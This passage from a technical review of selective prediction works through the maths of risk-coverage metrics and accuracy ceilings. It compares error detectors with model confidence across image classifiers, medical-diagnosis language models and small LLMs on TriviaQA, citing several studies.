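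*dc* = *a*·*dt* + (1 − *a*)·*df*

so the average is

AUGRC = *a*(1 − *a*)·∫*f* *dt* + (1 − *a*)²·∫*f* *df*

The second integral is ½, because *f* runs from 0 to 1. The first is the share of right-wrong pairs in which the wrong answer scores higher, or 1 − AUROC. Therefore

AUGRC = *a*(1 − *a*)(1 − AUROC) + ½(1 − *a*)²

The ten answers have an AUROC of 20/24, so the area is 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. Plotting accepted errors against coverage and joining the points with straight lines gives the same area.

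Traub and colleagues also explain the identity by drawing two answers at random. They equate the AUGRC with the probability that both are wrong, or that one is wrong and is ranked above the right one. Their formula is correct, but the AUGRC is half that probability, because both answers are wrong with probability (1 − *a*)² and the formula contains half of this.

If two detectors rank the same answers, the last term cancels, and the detector with the higher AUROC has an AUGRC that is lower by *a*(1 − *a*) times the difference in AUROC. That factor is 0.0475 at 95% accuracy, 0.16 at 80%, 0.25 at 50% and 0.16 again at 20%. It is proportional to the number of pairs of one right and one wrong answer that the detector has to order. Among 100 answers, there are 475 such pairs if 95 are right and 2,500 if 50 are right, so ordering an extra tenth of the pairs correctly lowers the AUGRC about five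 times as much at 50% accuracy as at 95%.

Averaged over coverages, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 lets through fewer errors than one with an AUROC of 0.75. The difference is about 5 errors per 1,000 inputs at 95% model accuracy, 16 at 80%, 25 at 50% and 16 at 20%. These reductions are 36%, 27%, 13% and 4% of the errors that the weaker detector lets through. The percentage shrinks because the term ½(1 − *a*)², which no ranking can reduce, grows quickly as the model's accuracy *a* falls.

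Traub and colleagues' derivatives of the AUGRC can also be used to compare improving the detector with improving the model. At an AUROC of 0.75 and a base accuracy of 95%, raising accuracy by one percentage point with the AUROC unchanged lowers the AUGRC by the same amount as raising the AUROC by 5.8 points. The equivalent AUROC gain is 2.2 points at 80% accuracy, 2.0 at 50% and 4.1 at 20%. By this measure, improving the detector comes closest to matching the benefit of improving the model at middling accuracies, though a point of accuracy still lowers the AUGRC more than a point of AUROC does.

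### Two detectors at a fixed coverage

An average over all coverages may be of little use to someone who runs a system at only one. Calculating selective accuracy at a single coverage requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. The simplest is that scores for right and wrong answers are both normally distributed with equal variance. An AUROC of 0.75 then means that right answers score 0.95 standard deviations higher on average than wrong ones, and an AUROC of 0.85 means 1.47. For each base accuracy, the calculation finds the threshold that gives the required coverage and then applies the formula for *S*.

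The results below are calculations and not measurements.

| Coverage | Base accuracy | *S*, AUROC 0.75 | *S*, AUROC 0.85 | Lead in points | Remaining errors removed | Gap to ceiling closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 97.0% | 98.1% | 1.1 | 38% | 38% |
| 80% | 80% | 86.2% | 89.6% | 3.4 | 25% | 25% |
| 80% | 50% | 57.6% | 60.3% | 2.7 | 6% | 55% |
| 80% | 20% | 23.8% | 24.6% | 0.8 | 1% | 67% |
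| 20% | 95% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 0.7 | 70% | 70% |
| 20% | 80% | 95.2% | 98.4% | 3.2 | 67% | 67% |
| 20% | 50% | 80.4% | 91.2% | 10.8 | 55% | 55% |
| 20% | 20% | 44.7% | 58.3% | 13.6 | 25% | 25% |

At 80% coverage, the better detector's lead in percentage points grows and then shrinks as the model's accuracy falls. At 95% accuracy, the lead is small because 1,000 inputs produce only 50 wrong answers, of which the weaker detector lets 24 through and the better one 15. At 20% accuracy, only 200 of the model's 1,000 answers are right, and the system must give 800. The weaker detector already keeps 190 of the right answers, and the better one keeps 197. At a fixed coverage, a better ranking can only replace wrong answers with right ones, so it can gain little when either kind is scarce.

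At 20% coverage, the lead is larger in each lower row of the table. With a base accuracy of 20%, the system answers 200 of every 1,000 inputs. About 89 of those answers are right with the weaker detector and 117 with the better one, so many right answers are still withheld and could be swapped in. But the lead peaks between rows, at about 15 points near a base accuracy of 30%. At 50% coverage, it peaks at 8.5 points at a base accuracy of 50%, and at 80% coverage, it peaks at 3.7 points near 70%.

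With both AUROCs fixed, a monitor's lead over confidence at 20% coverage is about 16 times as large when the model is 50% accurate as when it is 95% accurate. A lead that grows as the model gets worse therefore doesn't show that the monitor got better at spotting errors or that confidence got worse. Similarly, a lead that shrinks at high coverage is poor evidence that the monitor has failed.

As accuracy falls, the stronger detector removes a smaller share of the remaining errors at both coverages, even where its lead in points grows. At 80% coverage, the share of the gap to the ceiling that it closes falls from 38% to 25%, then rises to 67% because the ceiling drops to 25% and the weaker detector is already close to it.

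These numbers depend on the assumption that scores are normally distributed. Two detectors with the same AUROC can perform differently at 20% coverage, for instance if one gives a few wrong answers very high scores. The AUGRC identity and the gain and odds formulas hold for any distribution of scores.

### The accuracy ceiling

A gate can't pass more than all of the right answers. Since *t* is at most 1, *S* = *a*·*t*/*c* is at most *a*/*c*, and since *S* is a share it is also at most 1. Together these give

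*S* ≤ min(1, *a*/*c*)

The ceiling also limits coverage, because a system with selective accuracy *S* can answer at most *a*/*S* of its inputs. For a required accuracy of 90%, or odds of 9, the next table gives the coverage that each detector allows, again calculated with normal scores, and the factor by which a gate has to multiply the odds.

| Base accuracy | Odds must rise by a factor of | Coverage, AUROC 0.75 | Coverage, AUROC 0.85 | Coverage, perfect detector |
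|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.25 | 59% | 79% | 89% |
| 50% | 9 | 4% | 23% | 56% |
| 20% | 36 | under 0.1% | 2% | 22% |

At a base accuracy of 50%, the system can answer nearly a quarter of its inputs with the better detector but almost none with the other. At 20%, it can answer few inputs with either detector.

Reaching the ceiling would require a detector that perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. Rabanser and Papernot point out that some errors are unpredictable from the input, so even the best possible detector may fall well short. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a model always predicts heads, the ceiling at 50% coverage is 100%, but no detector that scores predictions before the toss can do better than 60%. So no detector can meet a target above the ceiling, and a target below it may also be out of reach.

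Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2023), in *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know*, used the ceiling to study models trained with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any one person's record can influence the model. This usually lowers accuracy. They measured how far each model fell below its own ceiling, because matching accuracies by stopping the better models' training early would also have changed the level of privacy. They concluded that stronger privacy harms selective prediction more than the loss of accuracy alone would. A private model with a gate could still match the accuracy of an ordinary model without one, but it had to withhold many more answers as the privacy requirement tightened.

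Some of that extra withholding is unavoidable. If accuracy drops from 90% to 60%, even a perfect detector can restore 90% accuracy on only two thirds of inputs. The average distance to the ceiling is the excess AURC, which depends on base accuracy. A larger distance for the more private models is therefore weak evidence of a worse ranking, unless the models being compared have similar accuracy.

Their artificial example is more convincing on this point. They trained models on 1,000 ordinary points and one outlier of another class. Three models with different levels of privacy all misclassified the outlier, but the more private ones were more confident in the wrong class.

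### Rare diseases: too few right answers to select

In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) applied the ceiling to medical diagnosis. They took 2,000 records from a public collection, each listing a patient's findings and confirmed diagnosis. They gave the findings to language models and asked for a ranked list of up to five possible diseases, with a stated confidence for each. In 939 of the records, the disease was ultra-rare, meaning it affects fewer than ten people in a million.

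Eight small models that a hospital could run on its own computers ranked the correct ultra-rare disease first in 0.7% to 4.6% of cases. At 10% coverage, the highest accuracy they could reach is therefore 7% to 46%, depending on the model. No way of scoring the same answers could make half of the answers kept correct, because that would require a base accuracy of at least 5%. Jiang and colleagues write that a more accurate model, a longer list of suggestions or a less demanding target could help instead.

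One of these models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, had stated confidence that separated its right answers from its wrong ones well on ultra-rare cases, with an AUROC of 0.905 under a slightly looser rule for matching disease names. But only 4.3% of its first choices were right. On the 16% of cases where it was most confident, it was right 16% of the time. That is nearly four times its base accuracy but still too low for a clinician to rely on. Even a perfect detector would have reached only 27% at the same coverage.

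More accurate models have higher ceilings. Among five models trained for medicine, two had base accuracies of 6.7% and 7.6%, so their ceilings at 10% coverage were 67% and 76%. Three configurations of DeepSeek-V4, a much larger model, scored between 15.8% and 22.4%, so the ceiling for each was 100%. The 22.4% score comes from a configuration that returned answers for only 849 of the 939 cases, and the missing cases were harder. Jiang and colleagues also checked the ceiling at 10% coverage for 29 combinations of a system and a group of cases, including tasks outside rare disease. The ceiling was below 50% in only seven, all involving ultra-rare diseases.

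The result also depends on what counts as a right answer. If the correct disease only has to be in the top five, four of the eight small models are no longer ruled out. A specialist who works through the whole list might accept that definition, but it doesn't work for a system that endorses a single diagnosis.

A detector can perform poorly even when the ceiling is high. Llama-3.1-8B gets 4.6% of all ultra-rare cases right, so at 2% to 3% coverage a perfect detector could select only correct answers, for a ceiling of 100%. Selecting by the model's own confidence gave only about 11% accuracy, even with ties broken in its favour.

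### A weak gate on a better ranker

Programs that compare a patient's findings with catalogued descriptions of diseases did better on these cases than the small models. One of them, Exomiser, is in clinical use. Jiang and colleagues ran it without the genetic data it normally also uses. They counted an answer as correct if Exomiser ranked the responsible gene first, which it did in 13.3% of ultra-rare cases.

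Two detectors were tested on Exomiser's answers. One was the first candidate's score, and the other was the top-two margin, the difference between the first and second candidates' scores. The tenth of cases with the largest margins had an accuracy of 29.0% (95% interval 17.7% to 42.7%). The first candidate's score could not pick out a top tenth because 228 cases tied for the highest value. Depending on which of those cases were chosen, accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 4.3%.

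By the formulas, the margin passed 22% of Exomiser's right answers and 8% of its wrong ones, which multiplies the odds that an answer is right by about 2.7. Qwen's confidence multiplied the odds by 4.2, though at somewhat higher coverage, but the answers it selected were still right less often than Exomiser's because Exomiser was the more accurate ranker. With Exomiser's acceptance rates, a model that was right half the time would be right on 73% of the answers it passed, and a model that was right 80% of the time would be right on 91%.

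Exomiser's results on more common diseases allow a rough test of the odds rule. For these diseases, the margin raised accuracy from 21.2% to 40.9% at 10% coverage, a gain of 19.7 points, compared with 15.7 points for ultra-rare diseases. The odds of being correct rose by almost the same factor in both groups, 2.6 for the more common diseases and 2.7 for the ultra-rare ones. Lower base accuracy could therefore fully explain the smaller point gain on ultra-rare diseases. But the interval for the ultra-rare group is consistent with any factor from about 1.4 to 4.9, so the close match may be due to chance.

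Jiang and colleagues also built a program that ranks diseases by the patient's findings. It ranked the right disease first in 25.4% of the collection's 4,780 ultra-rare records. At 10% coverage, answers selected by the program's margin were 81.0% accurate, 35 points higher than the 45.8% for answers selected by its top score.

In another of the study's comparisons, at 10% coverage, a system built around this program beat the language models' own confidence by an average of 64.1 points for the seven models that the ceiling limited, and by 2.1 points for the three that it did not. Jiang and colleagues warn against reading a trend into this, and it isn't direct evidence that a monitor becomes more useful as accuracy falls. Their system was 74% to 83% accurate with every model, so its lead mostly reflects how low the ceiling held the model's own answers. The system also replaced many of those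 answers with its own, as it must have done to exceed a ceiling of 46%. A detector that leaves the answers unchanged can't gain an advantage this way.

Some patient records and disease descriptions came from the same publications, which made the program look more accurate than it would be on new patients. The 25.4% figure already allows for some of this overlap. Under a stricter correction, base accuracy fell to 5.2% and accuracy at 10% coverage fell to 12.3%. Across the range of corrections, the margin raised accuracy to between 2.4 and 3.3 times its base level, which Jiang and colleagues consider the stable result.

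But the maximum possible value of this ratio depends on base accuracy. It is 3.9 at a base accuracy of 25.4%, and 10 at a base accuracy of 5.2% with 10% coverage. A similar ratio therefore represents a much weaker gate at the lower accuracy. The margin multiplied the odds by 12.5 at the higher accuracy and by 2.6 at the lower, and its AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.65. In this case, both the model's accuracy and the detector's ranking got worse.

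### When accuracy stays the same

One detector's lead over another can also grow while base accuracy stays the same. Jiang and colleagues showed this with a program that matches 12,741 mentions of diseases in medical text to entries in a catalogue. For each mention, they added the same random amount to every candidate's score. This didn't change the candidates' ranking, so base accuracy stayed at 77.6%. The margin's AUROC also stayed the same, at 0.796, because the added amount cancels out in the subtraction. As the random amounts grew, the top score's AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.531, so the margin's lead increased from 0.02 to 0.27.

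They also proved that it is impossible to tell which detector is better from only the base accuracy and the scores on unmarked answers. Their proof uses a model that is right half the time, with a top score and margin that vary independently. Suppose the model is right exactly when the margin is in the upper half of its range. At 50% coverage, selecting by margin then gives 100% accuracy and selecting by top score gives 50%. If the model is instead right exactly when the top score is in the upper half of its range, the two results swap. The scores and base accuracy are identical in both cases, so choosing the better detector requires answers marked right or wrong.

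## Why can confidence lose ground to a monitor when a model does worse?

The calculations above held each detector's ranking quality fixed. If confidence ranks worse as accuracy falls, or the monitor ranks better, the monitor gains more than those calculations show. Several mechanisms can have this effect, though some depend on accuracy only indirectly.

### What a better ranking can recover

Selective accuracy usually falls short of the accuracy ceiling, and bad ranking is only one reason. Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources:

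- noise in the task, where inputs that look the same have different right answers;
- a weak model, which makes mistakes that a better one would avoid;
- ranking error, where the detector accepts answers that are less likely to be right than some it withholds;
- chance variation in a test set of limited size;
- practical problems, mainly incomplete training and distribution shift.

They argue that the gap is, with high probability, no larger than the sum of these terms:

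ceiling − *S* ≤ ε(noise) + ε(weak model) + ε(ranking) + ε(sample) + ε(practical)

Suppose we knew the probability that the model answers each input correctly. Ranking error at coverage *c* is the average of this probability over the fraction *c* of inputs where it is highest, minus its average over the inputs the detector accepts. It is the main term that a new detector can reduce without changing the model.

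How much of the gap a monitor can close depends on what causes it. In the earlier example of the biased coin, the gap at 50% coverage was 40 points and all of it came from noise, so no detector could close it. Suppose instead that 60% of the coins have two heads and 40% have two tails, and a camera shows which is which. A model that always predicts heads with the same confidence again has a gap of 40 points, but a monitor with access to the camera could close it completely.

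The two-tailed coins also show that the terms don't add up to the gap. A better model would call tails for those coins, so the weak-model term is 40 points. Ranking error is 40 points as well. The sum is twice the gap because both terms count the same mistakes. (This follows Rabanser and Papernot's description of the weak-model term in words. Their printed formula gives a non-zero value even for some perfect classifiers.)

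Their experiments with Gemma 3, an open language model from Google, should be read with similar care. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the average gap to the ceiling was 0.107 for the version with 4 billion parameters and 0.082 for the version with 12 billion. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that a larger model narrows the gap. But the gap also depends on base accuracy, *a*, which rose from 59.6% to 74.5%. A random ranking has an average gap of −*a* ln *a*, which is 0.308 for the smaller model and 0.219 for the larger. The gap with confidence was therefore 35% of the random ranking's gap for the smaller model and 37% for the larger. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it was 35% for both, at accuracies of 56.2% and 68.9%. By this rough measure, the weaker model's confidence ranked its answers about as well as the stronger model's did.

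Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores can't reduce ranking error. Histogram binning can make it worse, because it gives every score in a range the same value and so creates ties. Rabanser and Papernot show how temperature scaling can change the order, using a three-class model with logits of −2, −3 and −3 for one input and 0, −0.1 and −3 for another. At a temperature of 1, the top probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512. At a temperature of 3, they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second input now ranks higher. The first input's top probability falls more because the higher temperature moves probability to two moderately likely alternatives.

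Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are very rare because the two top probabilities are equal only at isolated temperatures. That probably understates how often swaps happen, since a pair can stay swapped after the temperature passes the crossing point. Still, on CIFAR-100, a benchmark like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, though it also changes some of the answers.

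### Overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs

A softmax has to divide all the probability among the classes a model was trained on. Ordinary training doesn't specifically encourage an even spread when an input is unlike anything in the training data, so the model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), Kamath, Jia and Liang trained a question-answering model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on mixtures of SQuAD and five other question sets. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions. Their monitor was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It used features such as the length of the text and the model's five highest probabilities to predict whether an answer was right. They trained it on SQuAD questions and a further set of unfamiliar ones, which did not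 have to resemble those in the test. At a required accuracy of 80%, the system could answer 48% of questions when it used the model's top probability to decide which to answer, and 56% when it used the monitor.

The mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs matters, because overconfidence that affects all unfamiliar inputs equally doesn't change how they rank against each other. A hypothetical test with 200 questions illustrates this.

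| Questions | Answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, high confidence | 50 | 48 |
| Familiar, low confidence | 50 | 37 |
| Unfamiliar, high confidence | 50 | 25 |
| Unfamiliar, low confidence | 50 | 10 |

The model answers 60% of all questions correctly. At 50% coverage, selecting by confidence means accepting the two high-confidence groups, and 73% of those answers are right. A monitor that detects familiar questions can be used to accept the answers to those instead, and 85% of them are right. If every question is unfamiliar, the model's accuracy drops to 35% and detecting familiar questions no longer helps. Either detector then does best by accepting the high-confidence answers, half of which are right. The monitor's lead therefore shrinks from 12 points to zero as the model's accuracy falls from 60% to 35%.

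In newer tests where all the inputs shift, Rabanser and Papernot applied corruptions such as blur and noise to CIFAR-10 images. Selective accuracy fell further below its ceiling as the corruption became more severe, and they describe the classifiers as confidently wrong. But even if confidence had always ranked predictions at random, the gap would grow from 0.05 at a base accuracy of 95% to 0.18 at 80%. A wider gap is therefore weak evidence that confidence has become worse at ranking predictions.

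Shin and Kim report AUROC, a more direct measure. For the image model ViT-B/16, the AUROC of the top probability was 0.88 on ordinary ImageNet photographs. It averaged 0.85 to 0.86 on photographs with artificial noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortion, and was 0.83 on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Judging from the AUGRC they report, average accuracy across all the shifted tests was roughly two thirds, compared with 84.5% on ordinary photographs. Accuracy therefore fell by nearly 20 points, while the average AUROC of confidence fell by only about 2 points.

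The result was very different on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that a ResNet-50 classifier got wrong. The AUROC of confidence dropped to 0.68 for ViT-B/16 and to 0.55, close to chance, for the ResNet-50 that Shin and Kim tested. The second figure is probably low partly because the photographs were selected using a ResNet-50's errors. The drop in AUROC seems to depend at least as much on the kind of shift as on the number of errors it causes.

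### What one probability leaves out

Just before its final layer, ViT-B/16 represents an image as 768 numbers, called features, from which it calculates the top probability. Shin and Kim point out that, to a first approximation, a small change in the features can affect that probability along only one direction out of 768. An image can therefore differ from every training example of its predicted class without the model's confidence falling much. So confidence ignores some of the information in the features, though most of the other 767 directions may have nothing to do with errors.

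Shin and Kim compared many ways of measuring distance in feature space to see which were worth adding to confidence. Measuring an image's distance to its predicted class instead of to the whole training set raised the AUROC of distance scores by 5.6 points. The advantage shrank to about 0.2 points once they combined the scores with the top probability. They attribute this to the final layer already using the directions that separate the classes, so a distance along those directions mostly repeats the information in confidence.

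Their monitor, CANARY, removes those directions first:

1. Collect the features of the training images that the classifier gets right, and find the 512 directions in which they vary most. Discard these directions and keep the rest, called the residual, which has 256 numbers for ViT-B/16.
2. For a new image, find the training images of the predicted class whose residuals are closest to its own, and record the distance to the hundredth closest.
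3. Convert this distance into a percentile, *s*ᵣ, which is the share of correctly classified validation images that lie further away. Convert the top probability into a percentile, *s*ₘ, in the same way, so that a high value always means a typical right answer.
4. Combine the two as *w* ln *s*ₘ + (1 − *w*) ln *s*ᵣ, with the weight *w* fixed beforehand on ordinary ImageNet images.

Shin and Kim tested five models under 77 conditions each, for a total of 385 tests. The conditions were 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, plus ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. CANARY's AUROC matched or beat the top probability's in 379 tests and was never more than 0.0002 lower. Its excess AURC matched or beat the top probability's in 382.

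The gains were small, however. The largest average gain among the five models was 0.88 AUROC points, for EfficientNet-B4. For that model, CANARY reduced accepted errors from about 155 to 153 per 1,000 inputs, averaged over coverages. For ViT-B/16, it removed 0.2 per 1,000.

Shin and Kim noticed that CANARY helped most in models whose confidence was worst at ranking correct predictions above errors on ordinary images, and they call this the headroom law. Their results for nine models also show that this pattern has little to do with accuracy. Base accuracy and the AUROC of confidence in this table come from ordinary ImageNet images.

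| Model | Base accuracy | AUROC of confidence | CANARY's average gain under shift, in AUROC points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 85.8% | 0.884 | 0.10 |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.5% | 0.878 | 0.08 |
| ViT-S/16 | 81.4% | 0.876 | 0.11 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.4% | 0.876 | 0.12 |
| DINOv2 | 83.8% | 0.874 | 0.19 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.8% | 0.871 | 0.45 |
| ViT-B/16, other fine-tuning | 85.1% | 0.865 | 0.42 |
| Swin-B | 85.3% | 0.861 | 0.79 |
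| EfficientNet-B4 | 82.7% | 0.848 | 0.88 |

Across these models, the gain correlates at −0.94 with the AUROC of confidence and at only 0.21 with base accuracy. ResNet-50, the least accurate model, gained little, while ConvNeXt-B gained almost four times as much despite being as accurate as any.

Of the two versions of ViT-B/16, the one with weaker confidence gained about five times as much from the monitor, although it was slightly more accurate. Shin and Kim conclude that the quality of confidence drives the gain. This is plausible, but a single pair can't prove it because fine-tuning also changes the features that CANARY uses. The pair does show that a monitor's contribution can grow without the model becoming less accurate.

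The gains probably differ because confidence leaves more useful information in the features of some models than others. "Headroom" seems a weaker explanation. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, so confidence had 15 points of room for improvement in EfficientNet-B4 and 12 in ViT-B/16, yet the gains differed by a factor of 11. The choice of *w* also reinforces the pattern. It was 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4 and 0.95 for the models with the best confidence, and at 0.95 CANARY is almost identical to the top probability.

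The law compares models and doesn't predict which test will bring the largest gain. ResNet-50's confidence was close to chance at separating correct answers from errors on ImageNet-A, yet CANARY raised its AUROC by only 0.25 points. EfficientNet-B4 gained 2.8 points on ImageNet-R but 1.6 on ImageNet-A, although its confidence was much worse at separating them on ImageNet-A. CANARY can't detect an error when an image looks like a typical member of the wrong class, and Shin and Kim acknowledge that some natural photographs do.

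### Too few errors to learn from

Falling accuracy can also make a monitor better. A monitor that learns from answers marked right or wrong needs examples of both, and an accurate model makes few errors. Among 2,000 marked answers, there are 100 errors if the model is 95% accurate, 400 at 80% and 1,000 at 50%. Below 50%, right answers are scarcer than errors, and at 20% there are only 400 of them. The monitor should therefore benefit most from the change in its examples as accuracy falls towards 50%.

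Using the classifier's own training images makes the shortage worse, because deep networks often get nearly all of them right. To get around this, Corbière, Thome and colleagues left the classifier unchanged and trained a second network, ConfidNet, to estimate the probability that the classifier gave to the *true* class (*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, 2019). This probability is available for every training image because the true class is known. The classifier must be right if the probability is above one half, and wrong if it is below one divided by the number of classes.

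ConfidNet's target is more informative than a plain right-or-wrong label because it also distinguishes between right answers. Suppose the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.99 for one image and 0.55 for another. Both answers are right, but only the second was close to being an error, and ConfidNet can learn from the difference. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), which also studies ConfidNet, reports that this finer target improves error detection when very few errors are available for training. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) found that making ConfidNet deeper did not improve its estimates. A shortage of informative examples could explain this, but so could a lack of further useful information in the classifier's features.

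In a later experiment, Rabanser and Papernot trained a ResNet-18 on 80% of a dataset's training images and used the remaining 20% to train a monitor, a small network that predicted the classifier's errors from its features. They tracked how much more accurate the monitor was than the classifier's own confidence as the classifier's training went on. The monitor's advantage barely changed on CIFAR-10, grew clearly on CIFAR-100, and grew more on StanfordCars, which has 196 classes of car.

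The change from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 is what we would expect if the monitor had too few errors to learn from on CIFAR-10. In 10,000 held-out images, a classifier that is 93.5% accurate, like Geifman and El-Yaniv's on CIFAR-10, makes 650 errors. One that is 77.3% accurate, like the ResNet-18 that Shin and Kim tested on CIFAR-100, makes about 2,270. StanfordCars fits this explanation less well, because the held-out fifth of its roughly 8,000 training images may have contained no more errors than CIFAR-10's. Confidence may have been worse on StanfordCars, which is how Rabanser and Papernot interpret the result. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could train the same monitor several times on the same classifier's answers, varying only the number of errors among them.

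The extra errors help only if someone retrains the monitor on them. A monitor trained on an accurate model's answers does not benefit from the new errors if it isn't retrained when the inputs change.

### Groups for which confidence works backwards

A model's average accuracy can hide a group of inputs on which it is usually wrong. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues give an example on the Stanford AI Lab's blog, in a summary of their paper *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021). Doctors often treat pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, with a chest drain, so a model trained on X-rays can learn to use the drain as a sign of the disease. It then tends to miss the disease in untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis matters most.

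Jones and colleagues expected abstention to help such groups, since more of their answers are wrong and a good detector should withhold more of them. On five datasets, they plotted the accuracy of the least accurate group as coverage fell. On CelebA, a hair colour classification task, that group's accuracy went down. On bird photographs, chest X-rays and toxic comments, it sometimes fell and sometimes rose, but never by more than 10 points except at very low coverage, where few answers remain and the results are noisy. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it rose slowly but stayed below 80% until coverage was very low. Average accuracy rose reliably on all five datasets.

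One explanation uses the margin of an answer, which is its confidence if the answer is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. A gate with threshold τ accepts right answers with margins above τ and wrong answers with margins below −τ. If the distribution of margins is "left-log-concave", raising the threshold always raises accuracy on the accepted answers when base accuracy is at least 50%, and always lowers it when base accuracy is under 50%. Roughly, the condition means that the lower tail of the distribution thins out at least as fast as an exponential curve. The normal distribution satisfies it.

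Suppose margins in the majority group are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the model is right on 84% of that group. In the minority group, the mean is −0.5 with the same standard deviation, and the model is right on 31%. If the model answers only when the margin is at least 1 from zero, accuracy rises to 96% in the majority and falls to 18% in the minority. It falls in the minority because most of that group's margins are negative, so the most confident answers are mostly wrong.

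The model's overall accuracy falls if the minority becomes a larger share of the inputs, and confidence gets worse with it:

| Minority's share of inputs | Base accuracy | Selective accuracy | Factor by which the gate multiplies the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 90% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 57% | 63% | 1.3 |

If the gate had kept multiplying the odds by 2.4, selective accuracy in the second row would have been 76%. It is 13 points lower because confidence ranks the answers less well, even though the model and its confidence scores within each group are the same in both rows. A monitor that detected the minority group could withhold those answers.

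In this account, low accuracy within a group directly causes confidence to rank badly if the margins have the required shape, which they don't always have. Qwen2.5-VL-32B got nearly all the ultra-rare diseases wrong, yet its stated confidence ranked its few right answers well. A classifier with many classes, or a model that can detect when it is guessing, may give most of its errors low scores.

It isn't clear that a monitor would do better in practice. Jones and colleagues tested the top probability and a score based on how the output varies when parts of the network are switched off at random. Both assigned too much confidence to errors in the worst groups. A trained monitor might have the same weakness, since a hospital whose records contain few untreated patients also has few errors on those patients for the monitor to learn from. Their most promising remedy was to train the model to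 minimise the loss in whichever group has the highest. When groups had the same base accuracy, abstention improved them at about the same rate. The method requires knowing in advance which groups matter and which group each training example belongs to.

### When the monitor gets worse too

Several of these mechanisms suggest that monitors should overtake confidence as inputs get harder. Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, found no such trend. They tested BERT, an early language model, on 17 datasets covering question answering, duplicate questions and inference between sentences. No method beat confidence, measured as the model's top probability, consistently and by a considerable margin.

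On familiar data, most methods were slightly better than the top probability. The best reported average improvement for sentence inference was 0.28 in AURC, apparently in percentage points. On unfamiliar data, the improvement was about 0.08. On adversarial data, which is designed to mislead models, most methods were worse than the top probability. A score from repeated runs with parts of the network switched off worsened AURC by 1.76 on duplicate questions, and a trained monitor worsened it by 1.27 on sentence inference.

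The monitor that read the full input text did worse than the top probability almost everywhere. Varshney and colleagues suspect that the inputs answered correctly and incorrectly are too similar for a model to tell apart. Simpler monitors that used text lengths, output probabilities and the predicted label did better. On one dataset, "neutral" answers were right 76% of the time, compared with 94% for "entailment" and 91% for "contradiction", so a monitor could learn to give "neutral" answers lower scores. Such a rule works only while the same label stays unreliable.

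One of their monitors was the random forest that Kamath, Jia and Liang used successfully two years earlier. Two differences may explain the weaker result. Varshney and colleagues trained every monitor only on familiar data, whereas the earlier monitor was also trained on unfamiliar questions. They also evaluated each unfamiliar dataset separately, and as the invented test with 200 questions showed, recognising unfamiliar inputs can't improve the ranking when every input is unfamiliar.

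Shin and Kim's more recent comparison covers 19 alternatives to the top probability, none of which learns from marked errors. Most did worse than the top probability under shift. One of the 19, fDBD, estimates how far an image's features lie from the point where the classifier would choose another class. It beat the top probability on ImageNet-R for all five main models, by 1 to 4 AUROC points, but matched or beat it in only 40 of the 385 conditions overall.

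Detectors based on distance varied even more between models. Under artificial noise, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.80 on ConvNeXt-B and 0.37 on ViT-B/16, while the top probability had 0.86 on both. CANARY avoided such failures because it gives most of the weight to the top probability. Used alone, distance scores could fail where confidence was weakest. On ImageNet-A with ResNet-50, the top probability had an AUROC of 0.55 and the Mahalanobis distance had 0.41, so the distance ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not.

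## Do monitors of language models gain on confidence as accuracy falls?

Most of the tests so far used image classifiers, or early language models that choose from a fixed set of labels. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with token confidence in seven language models that write their own answers, ranging from GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) to Qwen2.5-7B (7 billion). All seven answered the same 500 trivia questions from TriviaQA. Their accuracies differ widely, so the results can show whether the probe does better relative to confidence when the model is less accurate.

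To measure confidence, Roy and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of the tokens in each answer and adjusted for the answer's length. To build the probe, they recorded activations at the end of the question and at the first four tokens of the answer, compressed these to between 97 and 184 numbers, and trained a logistic regression on them to predict whether the answer was right. They trained a separate probe for each model and tested it only on questions left out of its training.

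| Model | Base accuracy | AUROC of probe | AUROC of confidence | Probe's lead | Extra errors accepted per 1,000 inputs with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 | +0.008 | −1 |
| GPT-2 Small | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 | +0.032 | −4 |
| Pythia-410M | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 | −0.043 | 7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 | −0.025 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 | −0.023 | 5 |
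| Pythia-6.9B | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 | −0.101 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 | −0.081 | 19 |

The last column is the difference in AUROC multiplied by *a*(1 − *a*), as in the earlier comparison of two detectors, so it is an average over all coverages.

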